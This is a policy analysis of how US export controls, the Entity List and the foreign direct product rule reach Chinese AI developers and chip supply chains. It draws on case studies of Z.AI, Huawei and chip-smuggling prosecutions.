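# How Far Unilateral National Rules Can Reach Foreign AI Developers

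## How a national rule can bind a company in another country

A few companies train the most capable AI models, and most of them are headquartered in the United States or China. A government that wants to change what a foreign AI company does can negotiate with the company's home state, or it can act alone by making an extraterritorial rule. This is a national rule that applies to conduct or companies outside the country that made it. Governments have long used such rules to enforce trade embargoes and to keep military technology from rivals. The United States extended them to AI in October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Those licences matter most to developers of frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time, because training one takes thousands of such chips.

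A state acting alone can fine a foreign company, but it can collect only from property its officials can seize, and it can arrest only people who enter its territory or whom another state hands over. A Chinese developer whose engineers, bank accounts, servers and customers are all in China can therefore ignore an American judgment. Lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, which is the right to make a rule covering some conduct, from jurisdiction to enforce, which is the power to make people follow it. International law gives a state a fair amount of jurisdiction to prescribe rules for events abroad, but almost none to enforce them there.

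### The accepted grounds, and the American claim beyond them

Even the right to make the rule has limits. Under customary international law, the law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, a state needs a substantial connection to the conduct it regulates. Ruys and Ryngaert (2020), in *Secondary Sanctions*, named territory, nationality and security as the connections that count. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, sets out the grounds at more length in its *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*:

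- **Territory:** conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part within the state, and people and things present there.
- **Nationality:** what the state's own nationals do, at home or abroad.
- **Effects:** conduct abroad that has a substantial effect within the state, or that someone intends to have one.
- **Security:** certain conduct by foreigners abroad directed against the security of the state.

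The wording of the effects ground has since narrowed slightly. The fourth edition, as reprinted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page in an open online casebook, requires a substantial effect and no longer mentions an intended one.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model in China, on its own machines, with Chinese engineers. The United States cannot claim jurisdiction based on territory or nationality. If criminals later use the model against American hospitals, the effects ground may apply, but the training run itself has few identifiable effects in the United States. Even if one of these grounds applies, the laboratory has no assets in the United States for a court to seize.

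American export and sanctions law gets around this by basing jurisdiction on goods and money. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern the export and re-export of goods, software and technology with civilian uses. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover all items of US origin "wherever located". A US-origin chip therefore remains subject to them when it moves from a warehouse in Texas to a reseller in Malaysia and then to a buyer in Shenzhen, whoever owns it.

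Two further rules bring in goods made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under the EAR if its share of US content exceeds 25 per cent for most destinations, including China, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. A Japanese instrument worth $100,000 with $20,000 of controlled American parts would fall outside the EAR if shipped to China but under them if shipped to Iran. For some products BIS has set no minimum, including certain chipmaking machines that contain even one American integrated circuit. The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product with no American content. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends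 on American design software or machinery, so the rule reaches very far.

Ruys and Ryngaert think most of this goes beyond what international law permits. They argue that goods have no nationality, so an American part loses its legal tie to the United States once it leaves the country. If a Dutch firm builds an American component into its own machine, the component becomes part of a Dutch product. They make exceptions for goods that merely pass through the Netherlands on the way to Iran and for goods whose buyer promised the American exporter not to resell them there. They also reject the US practice of treating foreign subsidiaries of US companies as American, on the ground that a company has the nationality of the country where it was incorporated. And they doubt that paying in dollars, which usually means passing the money through a bank in the United States, ties a sale between two foreigners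 closely enough to American territory to justify applying US law. An American judge took the opposite view of dollar payments in 2016, in the prosecution of Reza Zarrab, and held that a transfer through a US bank is an export of services from the United States.

Other governments have sometimes won these arguments. In 1965 Washington ordered the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from shipping buses to China. A French court appointed a temporary administrator to carry out the sale, and Washington gave up. In 1982 the European Community protested against American rules that forbade the re-export of US parts to the Soviet Union for a gas pipeline, and President Reagan lifted them within the year. More recent protest has been weaker. Ruys and Ryngaert observe that when American authorities fined European banks over dollar payments, foreign governments complained more about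 the size of the fines than about the right to impose them. Washington has also kept to its position. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over machines that had reached SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, by re-export. The law firm Fenwick's note *Applied Materials pays $252 million penalty* interprets the settlement as a refusal by BIS to let "substantial transformation" abroad decide whether the EAR still apply, which is close to a rejection of the Dutch-product argument.

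### Primary and secondary measures

American lawyers distinguish primary from secondary sanctions by whom they restrain. *Second Thoughts on Secondary Sanctions* (Meyer, 2009) describes primary sanctions as restricting a country's own companies and citizens, and people within its territory, from dealing with the target. Secondary sanctions are penalties threatened against firms in third countries for dealing with the target, even when the dealing has no link to the sanctioning country. They are meant to stop foreign competitors from taking over business that domestic firms have had to give up. Ruys and Ryngaert also count fines for re-exports and dollar payments as secondary sanctions, because they consider the American link in such cases too weak to make the measure a domestic one.

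Whether a penalty is lawful depends more on its form than on its label. When the United States shuts a foreign bank out of the American financial system, it withdraws a privilege that general international law does not guarantee. Ruys and Ryngaert consider such denials of access presumptively lawful unless they breach a treaty. They point out that when the Arab League blacklisted companies that traded with Israel, the United States passed laws against cooperating with the boycott but never called it a breach of international law. They doubt the legality of fines, forfeitures and prison terms for trade between foreigners. Exclusion therefore has the firmer legal basis, and it is often also the penalty companies fear most, because a firm that earns much of its income in America can survive a fine more easily than losing access.

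### What a frontier developer needs from outside

A government that cannot regulate a foreign developer directly may still be able to regulate people the developer depends on. Anything it must get from outside its own country gives a foreign government a way to put pressure on the developer.

| What the developer needs | Who supplies it | Tool that acts on the supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | Chip designers, foundries, resellers | Entity List, de minimis rule, foreign direct product rule |
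| Rented computing power | Cloud firms and data centres in third countries | End-use controls |
| Access to stronger models | AI companies that sell it | Limits on whom those companies may serve |
| Money | Banks and investors | Blocking sanctions, secondary sanctions |
| Staff | Engineers and managers, some of them foreign nationals | Rules on what a state's nationals may do abroad, visa bans |
| Customers | Users and businesses in foreign markets | Fines, bans and conditions on market access |

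The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign parties that may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. An end-use control requires a licence because of what an item will be used for, whatever the item is. On 19 November 2026, BIS imposed one on advanced chips in data centres. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, it applies where the data centre provides "significant" computing power to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The chips may be lawfully in Malaysia, but whether a licence is needed depends on who uses them. BIS (2026) said the control was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing chip restrictions.

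Blocking sanctions freeze a party's property within a country's jurisdiction and forbid that country's people and companies to deal with the party. Most American sanctions programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Sanctions can also be narrower. For example, Congress's list of possible penalties for companies dealing with Iran includes banning Americans from investing in the company and excluding its officers from the United States. Conditions on market access differ from the other measures in the table because the rule-making state deals with the developer directly. A company that wants to sell in the European Union has to meet EU rules there or risk losing those sales.

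### Why a foundry in Taiwan obeys and a shell company in Texas does not

Apart from conditions on market access, most of these tools work through an intermediary between the rule-making state and the developer. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) shows how quickly an intermediary abroad can act on an American rule. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is the world's largest foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. On 19 November 2026, BIS closed a route by which some Chinese designers had ordered advanced chips without individual licences. The next day, two people familiar with the matter said TSMC had ordered a halt to the affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained an American licence. They said it had also told staff to look into customers' parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, including orders placed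 through subsidiaries in Europe or Japan.

A simple condition explains most of this behaviour. An intermediary complies when

*p × F + L > G*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities catch it, *F* is the penalty it would actually pay, *L* is the access it expects to lose (the value of its business with the rule-making country, multiplied by the chance of losing that business), and *G* is the profit from the forbidden trade.

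The law caps part of *F*. Under BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum administrative fine since January 2025 has been $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a large sale the second figure applies. If the seller's profit margin is 40 per cent, the expected fine exceeds the profit only when the chance of being caught is above 20 per cent (0.4 divided by 2). Applied Materials paid that maximum, $252 million on about $126 million of machines. Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, reported that the German firm Bosch was to pay only half the value of its sales to the Chinese company Huawei. At that rate, and with the same 40 per cent margin, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 80 per cent for the fine alone to deter a seller.

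The numbers in this example are invented. A Chinese customer that BIS has barred offers a large foundry a $500 million order, on which it would make $200 million. The maximum fine is $1 billion, so with a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the expected fine is $200 million, which cancels the profit. But the foundry also depends on American customers, machines and software, and this access is worth, say, $40 billion in future profit. If BIS also cuts off that access one time in ten when it catches such a firm, the foundry has a 2 per cent chance of losing it, which is an expected loss of $800 million. The total expected cost is then $1 billion, against a profit of $200 million. Even with a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the expected cost would be $250 million, and the foundry would still do better to refuse.

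The calculation is different for a small shell company that buys $50 million of chips, resells them to China and clears $10 million. It passes the profit to its owners immediately, leaving $1 million in the bank. The company could be fined $100 million, but the authorities could collect only $1 million, so a 20 per cent chance of being caught gives an expected loss of $200,000. It has no other business, so *L* is zero. Even if detection were certain, the company would lose only $1 million, a tenth of what it made. Raising the legal maximum would therefore change the foundry's calculation but not the shell company's.

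Real cases follow the same pattern, and both companies below were in the United States. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company run from a Houston suburb. The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to unlawfully exporting at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Dallas Express' *Houston man pleads guilty in $160M Nvidia AI chip smuggling ring* adds that they received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. In a separate case, described in the Department of Justice's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology*, prosecutors allege that four people used a Florida company, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and ship them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prison and the seizure of goods can deter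 people like these. Hsu faced up to ten years, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash. But prison deters only people the police can find, and the organiser of a shell company may live in a country that will not extradite them.

The condition assumes that a firm knows the rule applies and judges its own risk correctly, but firms can get either wrong. Applied Materials and Bosch broke the rules even though they had a great deal to lose. Firms can also be too cautious. Ruys and Ryngaert found that vague terms such as "significant" transactions lead foreign firms to refuse business that the law allows.

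The chance of being caught is the hardest of the four quantities to know, and probably the easiest to overestimate. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that violators exploit his office's small staff. Peters (2026) also said the financial penalties were too small to deter violators, and put his office's funding for the 2025 fiscal year at $87 million. BIS reports that its penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, though a single case, against the American design-software firm Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total.

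### Three tests for any tool

Each tool can fail in one of three places, which gives three questions to ask of it:

1. Does it reach the developer in law, either directly or through a supplier with something to lose?
2. Does it deny the developer something it cannot replace, by buying elsewhere, building its own or managing with less?
3. Can the enforcing government see a breach when one happens?

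A national rule can clearly apply to a foreign company and still be hard to enforce. The November 2026 rule on data centres plainly covers a Malaysian operator with American chips, but identifying the company behind a remote login is harder than inspecting a shipment at customs. A rule's reach also depends on how developers build models.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent efficiency for 90 days, give about 3 × 10^25 operations. A developer with half the chips can reach the same total by training for twice as long, and one with slower chips can use more of them, though this takes more electricity and more difficult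 engineering. US export rules set thresholds by a chip's total processing performance (TPP), a measure of its computing speed, because the speed of each chip determines how hard it is to make up for slower chips with more of them.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's ability for much less than the original research and computing cost. The developer needs nothing from abroad except a way to send the model questions, so no chip has to cross a border. The questions can look like an ordinary customer's to the company that runs the stronger model.

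An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download and run. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them, and a government cannot cut off access by threatening a supplier. The EAR also exclude published information and software. On a plain reading, a Chinese company that downloads an American open-weight model and trains it further needs no licence from BIS.

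## The Entity List: cutting off a named company

Most American export rules depend on what an item can do and which country it is going to, but the Entity List depends on who is buying. BIS began it in 1997 with four names, to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes, and it remained a minor tool for two decades. According to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study from the American non-profit research group MITRE, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year before 2018, but added 308 in 2024. The study counted 3,313 listed firms in 88 countries, 1,097 of them in China.

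### Getting on the list and getting off it

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce (which chairs it), State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal unless all members agree to wait. A majority is enough to add a company, and the procedure gives the company no hearing before the vote. An agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher committees and finally to the President.

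To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS restated this standard in a Federal Register (2025) notice about subsidiaries. Because risk is enough, the committee can list a company that has not acted against those interests.

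BIS publishes the names and addresses of the entities it lists, with a short statement of reasons that often covers a whole group. Some of these reasons are easy to check. In 2020 BIS listed Chinese companies for building up disputed reefs in the South China Sea, and the construction was visible in satellite pictures. In January 2025 it listed Zhipu, the Beijing developer now called Z.AI, saying that the company and its subsidiaries advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because BIS did not publish its evidence.

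A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove it, and the same timetable applies. Removal needs a unanimous vote, so a single agency can block it unless a higher body overrules that agency. Albertson and colleagues describe removals as rare and often the result of clerical errors. This weakens the list as a way of changing behaviour, because a developer that gave up its military contracts would have little reason to expect removal.

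### What a listing stops

Once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists a company, suppliers need a licence to send it the items its entry covers. For most Chinese entries, that means everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including office laptops and commercial software that could otherwise be exported to China without a licence. The requirement also applies when the listed company is only an intermediary in the deal. BIS allows almost no licence exceptions, which are standing permissions that cover many ordinary exports.

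Each entry also states how officials will treat license applications. They either weigh each one on its merits, under case-by-case review, or apply a presumption of denial, which means they expect to refuse unless the supplier persuades them otherwise. The vast majority of listed Chinese firms face a presumption of denial. This is not formally a ban, but a supplier has little reason to spend months on an application that will probably fail.

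A company on the Entity List can still sell its products, including to Americans. It can raise money outside the United States, and the listing does not stop American investors from buying its shares. It can also download published software and open-weight models, and buy anything that is not subject to the EAR, such as a Chinese chip that BIS has not brought under the foreign direct product rule. Other American lists cover some of these gaps. The Treasury lists Chinese military-industrial companies whose securities Americans may not buy, and a Pentagon list restricts defence contractors from doing business with the companies on it.

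### Four AI developers after listing

BIS put SenseTime, a company known for face recognition, on the Entity List in October 2019, together with the speech-recognition company iFlytek, over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Two years later, the Treasury put SenseTime on the investment list when it was about to sell shares in Hong Kong. The company postponed the sale and shut out American investors, but still went public on 30 December 2021, raising about $740 million.

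iFlytek and SenseTime then diverged. iFlytek's revenue rose from about 10 billion yuan in 2019 to about 23 billion in 2024, and since 2023 it has developed a family of language models, Spark, using Huawei chips. SenseTime's revenue was about 3.4 billion yuan in 2020 and 3.8 billion in 2024. The listing can hardly explain the difference, because BIS listed both companies on the same day for the same reason. SenseTime's sales of surveillance systems to Chinese cities collapsed in those years, which probably mattered more. iFlytek did lose a research partnership that it could not easily replace, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended in early 2020.

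The US added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory, to the list in March 2025. It was one of 80 additions, the vast majority of them Chinese, according to Macao News' *US puts dozens more Chinese firms on its technology blacklist*. BAAI kept publishing open-weight models, including one for controlling robots in June 2025 and one for images and video that October.

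Z.AI is the best case for judging how a listing affects a frontier developer, because its business is training large language models and it has published accounts. It released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-4.6 in September, GLM-4.7 in December, GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 by June and GLM-5.3 in August. The company said GLM-5.3 led open-source models on key benchmarks.

Z.AI had little trouble raising money after it was added to the Entity List. Two months later, in March 2025, investors backed by the city of Hangzhou put in more than a billion yuan. The company went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share. The price peaked at HK$2,980 on 26 June and had fallen to HK$740 by 17 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asked whether the rally reflected a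 real technological shift or too few shares being traded, so the price is weak evidence about the models. But the company did use it to raise cash, selling $4 billion of new shares in July and announcing a further $5 billion in shares and convertible bonds in September. The September money was for next-generation models, computing infrastructure and expansion, as Li (2026) reported in *Z.ai reloads with US$5 billion for China's AI race*.

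Judging by its accounts for the first half of 2026, Z.AI does not appear to have been cut off from its market. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) puts revenue at 954 million yuan ($142 million), about five times that of the same period of 2025. Research spending rose 34 per cent to 2.1 billion yuan. The company still lost 2.1 billion yuan, 12 per cent less than a year earlier.

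Computing power was harder to get. After GLM-5 came out, demand nearly exhausted Z.AI's capacity, and it temporarily stopped selling its main product, a subscription for programmers. Z.AI has told Yicai that it runs its models for customers on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips. In July, Chang (2026), citing unnamed sources in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, reported that the company had finished a one-gigawatt centre, equipped only with Chinese chips, for training models and serving customers. Z.AI also leases computing power, some of which could run on American chips, so it is unclear how far it can train its best models without them. In September its managers said that computing power no longer seriously limited short-term revenue growth.

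It is hard to tell how Z.AI would have done without the listing because the whole Chinese market was booming. The best comparison is with DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers that face the same national chip controls but that BIS has not listed. If the listing had added a large burden, Z.AI should have fallen behind them, and it has not visibly done so. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reported in November that limits on computing power outside China might delay GLM-5.5 to 2027 and were expected to hurt Moonshot too.

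### What economists find across many firms

The damage looks greater across all listed Chinese firms. Albertson and colleagues found enough accounting data on 149 of the 1,227 firms and compared their changes after listing with those of similar unlisted firms over the same years, between 2012 and 2024. Over the five years after listing, revenue averaged 58 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, total assets 36 per cent lower and staff numbers 33 per cent lower. Profit and solvency (the ability to pay debts) did not change significantly. The study is a poor guide to how many firms survived, because it includes only those still reporting at least three years after listing.

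Findings on how listing affects research conflict. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) identified 182 listed firms in a global patent database. They matched firms listed from 2013 to 2019 with unlisted ones in the same sector that had a similar patent history. Listed firms then applied for 9.9 per cent fewer patents, or 14.0 per cent fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had earlier worked with American inventors. That fits what happened to iFlytek, and it suggests that part of the harm comes from losing colleagues as well as equipment.

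Other studies suggest the opposite. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (2024) reports that listing raised research intensity among Chinese manufacturers by 16.58 per cent the following year. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (2025) finds increases in patent applications and research input among companies traded on mainland Chinese exchanges from 2017 to 2022.

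*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) offers a partial explanation. It uses data on manufacturing and IT companies traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2022, and matches each newly listed firm with an unlisted one of similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidy. Listed firms' research spending did not change significantly, but their total assets fell by about 6 per cent. Many studies measure research as a share of assets, so a firm can appear to do more research when its assets shrink. For example, if a firm keeps spending 10 million yuan on research while its assets fall from 200 million to 188 million, the ratio rises from 5 to 5.3 per cent, an increase of about 6 per cent. That would account for well under half of the 16.58 per cent, so some of the disagreement remains. The fall in assets is also uncertain, because it lost significance under a different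 estimation method.

They also found that government support for listed firms rose by about 23 per cent in the year of listing, and that the increase went mainly to firms under a presumption of denial. Firms under case-by-case review built up inventories instead. Beijing seems to have paid part of the cost of the stricter listings.

Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in income, which is hard to reconcile with a 58 per cent fall in revenue. This may be partly because they followed only publicly traded companies, and for only a year or so after they joined the Entity List. None of these studies isolates developers of large AI models, and there is reason to expect a smaller effect on them. The average firm on the Entity List is a manufacturer that needs American parts and tools. A language-model developer mainly needs advanced chips, which the national controls restrict whether or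 not BIS has listed the buyer, and much of the software it uses is free to download.

### New subsidiaries and the 50 per cent rule

Albertson and colleagues also warn that their data cannot show whether listed firms moved work into new companies. The law made that easy, because BIS has traditionally applied a "legally distinct" test, under which a listing covers a company and its branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless BIS names them too. When BIS listed Huawei in 2019, it also named 68 affiliates. It listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023, but added six of the group's subsidiaries only in March 2025, in the same batch as BAAI. One of the six, Inspur Electronic Information, reported revenue of about 80 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, about 90 per cent more than a year earlier. Some of those sales may have used parts it bought before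 the listing.

A supplier still breaks the rules if it knows a subsidiary is only a front for the listed parent. But BIS has to find each new company, and by the time it lists one, the parent may have registered another.

On 29 September 2025 BIS tried to end this with the affiliates rule, which it copied from the Treasury's practice in sanctions cases. The rule automatically extends a listing to any foreign company in which listed parties, alone or together, directly or indirectly own at least 50 per cent. In the example BIS gave, listed company A owns 35 per cent of C and listed company B owns 15 per cent. Their combined stake is 50 per cent, so the rule covers C, which faces the stricter of the restrictions on A and B. If C owns half of D, the rule covers D too, although A and B together have only a quarter of the economic interest in D.

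Exporters had to work out who owned their customers, and BIS could penalise them for an honest mistake. An exporter that knew a listed firm held a stake but could not learn its size had to resolve the doubt, find an exception or apply for a licence. A stake below half did not trigger the rule, though BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. A listed firm could therefore still avoid the rule by cutting its stake to 49 per cent and having a friendly partner hold the rest.

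The rule was in force for about six weeks. On 10 November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported a matching step the same day, in which China's commerce ministry would suspend its own controls on 16 American entities for two more months to carry out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks. The old test applies in December 2026, so a new subsidiary of Z.AI can buy American goods that need no licence for China until BIS names it. Advanced chips are an exception, because the November 2026 rule on data centres also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

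BIS has also added no names since October 2025, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS argues that the list loses value when it stops growing, because buying networks keep moving to new intermediaries.

### Would listing DeepSeek or Moonshot add anything?

A supplier already needs a licence to send an advanced AI chip to DeepSeek or Moonshot, as it does for any buyer in China. The November 2026 rule extends the licence requirement to significant computing power that these companies rent abroad. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. The controls most likely to slow a training run therefore apply to DeepSeek and Moonshot whether or not they are on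 the Entity List.

A listing would extend licence requirements to ordinary goods, such as general-purpose servers, networking equipment and commercial software. It would also change how officials treat licence applications. In January 2026 BIS began case-by-case review of applications to sell chips of roughly the H200's class to China. A developer listed under a presumption of denial would probably lose that review, even if its unlisted competitors kept it. How much this matters depends on how many licences BIS grants.

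Supporters can also point to enforcement, since CSIS found that six of the first seven export enforcement actions of 2026 came from Entity List violations. A listing makes a case simpler because officials need to show only that the item was subject to the EAR and that the buyer was listed, without arguing over a chip's performance. It also deters suppliers whose sales would have been legal. Albertson and colleagues cite research by Crosignani and others, which found that American exporters dropped Chinese customers well beyond those listed. The research also found that the Chinese firms made up for the loss with suppliers in China and third countries, while the American exporters lost profits and jobs.

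That last finding is a large part of the case against listing. Z.AI's record suggests that a developer can keep releasing competitive models and raise billions of dollars while on the list, and listing DeepSeek would give it another reason to move to Chinese chips, perhaps with a subsidy. A listing by itself also would not stop a developer from querying American models. Some proposals would have BIS list firms for distillation, but a listing made for that reason would have the same limits.

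The case for listing DeepSeek or Moonshot depends on whether BIS is licensing sales of H200-class chips to them. If it is, a listing could take away computing power that they would find hard to replace. If it is not, they would lose mostly things they can buy elsewhere, and while the affiliates rule is suspended, they could still buy many of those from American suppliers through a new subsidiary.

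## The foreign direct product rule: controlling chips made abroad

An Entity List entry covers only items subject to the EAR. BIS listed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and phone company, in May 2019, but the listing did not cover the parts Huawei needed most. Those were the main processors for its phones, which its subsidiary HiSilicon designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. TSMC lawfully went on making them for more than a year because the finished chips contained too little American content for the EAR to apply. BIS ended the trade in 2020 by rewriting the foreign direct product rule. It has since written further versions for AI chips, chipmaking machines and exports to Russia.

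### One chip, followed through the rule

The rule applies to a foreign-made product that meets two conditions. Its maker must have used specified American technology or equipment, and the product must be going to a specified destination or recipient. Each version of the rule has its own list of technologies and its own destinations.

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai designs an AI chip and sends the design to TSMC, which makes it on a 7-nanometre process. (In foundries' process labels, a lower number means smaller, more tightly packed transistors.) The chips are meant for a data centre in Guizhou, in south-west China.

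The de minimis rule does not cover this chip. If the chip sells for $10,000 and its package contains $300 of controlled American parts, the share is 3 per cent, far below the 25 per cent limit for China.

The foreign direct product rule does cover the chip. TSMC's production lines include machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Those machines are products of American technology on BIS's list, so the chip meets the rule's manufacturing condition. The version of the rule for AI chips also has a main threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Shanghai chip does 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 8,000. Because the chips are going to China,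 TSMC needs an American licence to ship them.

If TSMC sold the chips to a German bank instead, it would need no licence. The chips would still be subject to the EAR, so the bank would need a licence to resell them to China. The AI-chip version of the rule would not cover a slow washing-machine controller made on the same line, but TSMC would still need a licence to sell that controller to Huawei, because the Huawei version has no speed threshold.

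A manufacturer can avoid the de minimis rule by replacing American parts until their share is small enough. It would have to replace the machines in its factory to avoid the foreign direct product rule, and no foundry can yet do that for leading chips.

### Huawei loses TSMC and turns to SMIC

BIS first rewrote the rule in May 2020. The new version covered chips that foreign plants made to Huawei's own designs with American technology or equipment, and it allowed 120 days for chips already in production. Huawei could still buy a chip that another company, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, had designed for general sale. In August BIS closed that gap by covering any chip made with the specified technology if the supplier knew it was going to Huawei or into a Huawei product.

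TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when the ban began according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but TSMC's American customers and machines were worth much more to it. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, kept selling to Huawei after its two main competitors had stopped. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei $1.1 billion of drives, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

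Huawei's annual reports show how large the loss was, and how long it lasted:

| Year | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | 859 |
| 2020 | 891 |
| 2021 | 637 |
| 2022 | 642 |
| 2023 | 704 |
| 2024 | 862 |

Most of the fall in 2021 came from phones and other consumer products, whose sales halved from 483 billion yuan to 243 billion. Part of that drop came from Huawei's sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020. But Huawei sold Honor because the brand could no longer get chips, so the rule probably caused that part too. BIS licensed the American company Qualcomm to sell chips to Huawei, but only for 4G phones, which left Huawei without a competitive 5G model.

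In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with HiSilicon's new Kirin 9000S processor. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had made the processor on a 7-nanometre process. SMIC could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, because the Dutch government had never let their only maker, ASML, sell them to China. SMIC instead used ASML's older machines and printed the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and produces more defective chips.

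Defects spoil a much larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are larger. The share of good chips falls exponentially with area, roughly as *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives the area of the Kirin 9000S as about 107 square millimetres and that of a die of Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, as 665. If *D* were 0.2 (an invented figure, since SMIC does not publish its own), 81 per cent of the phone chips would work but only 26 per cent of the AI dies. The phone chip therefore gave SMIC a cheaper way to improve the process before it made large AI dies in volume.

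At the worst point, the rule cost Huawei about 250 billion yuan a year in sales, and it left the company without high-end phones for three years. Huawei survived these heavy losses on its other businesses and its home market, and by 2024 its revenue was within 4 per cent of its 2020 peak.

On paper the rule also covers SMIC's chips, because SMIC's factories contain American machines. But BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, so SMIC had much less left to lose than TSMC. BIS can still deter buyers outside China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain of Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export controls, with prison among the possible penalties. The warning could hurt Huawei in markets where it hopes to sell, such as Malaysia and Egypt, but a Chinese laboratory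 has little reason to worry about it.

### From one company to every advanced AI chip

The 2020 rules applied to named customers. In October 2022 BIS added a rule based on chip performance, which brought foreign-made chips above set levels under the EAR if they were made with American technology or equipment and were going to China. BIS also applied a stricter rule, like the one for Huawei, to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including iFlytek and SenseTime.

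Nvidia responded by selling versions of its chips to China with slower connections between them, just below the limits. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of October 2023, removed connection speed from the test and extended the controls to more than 40 other countries and to companies anywhere whose parent is headquartered in China. At the same time, BIS listed two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries then needed a licence to send these companies any chips made for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

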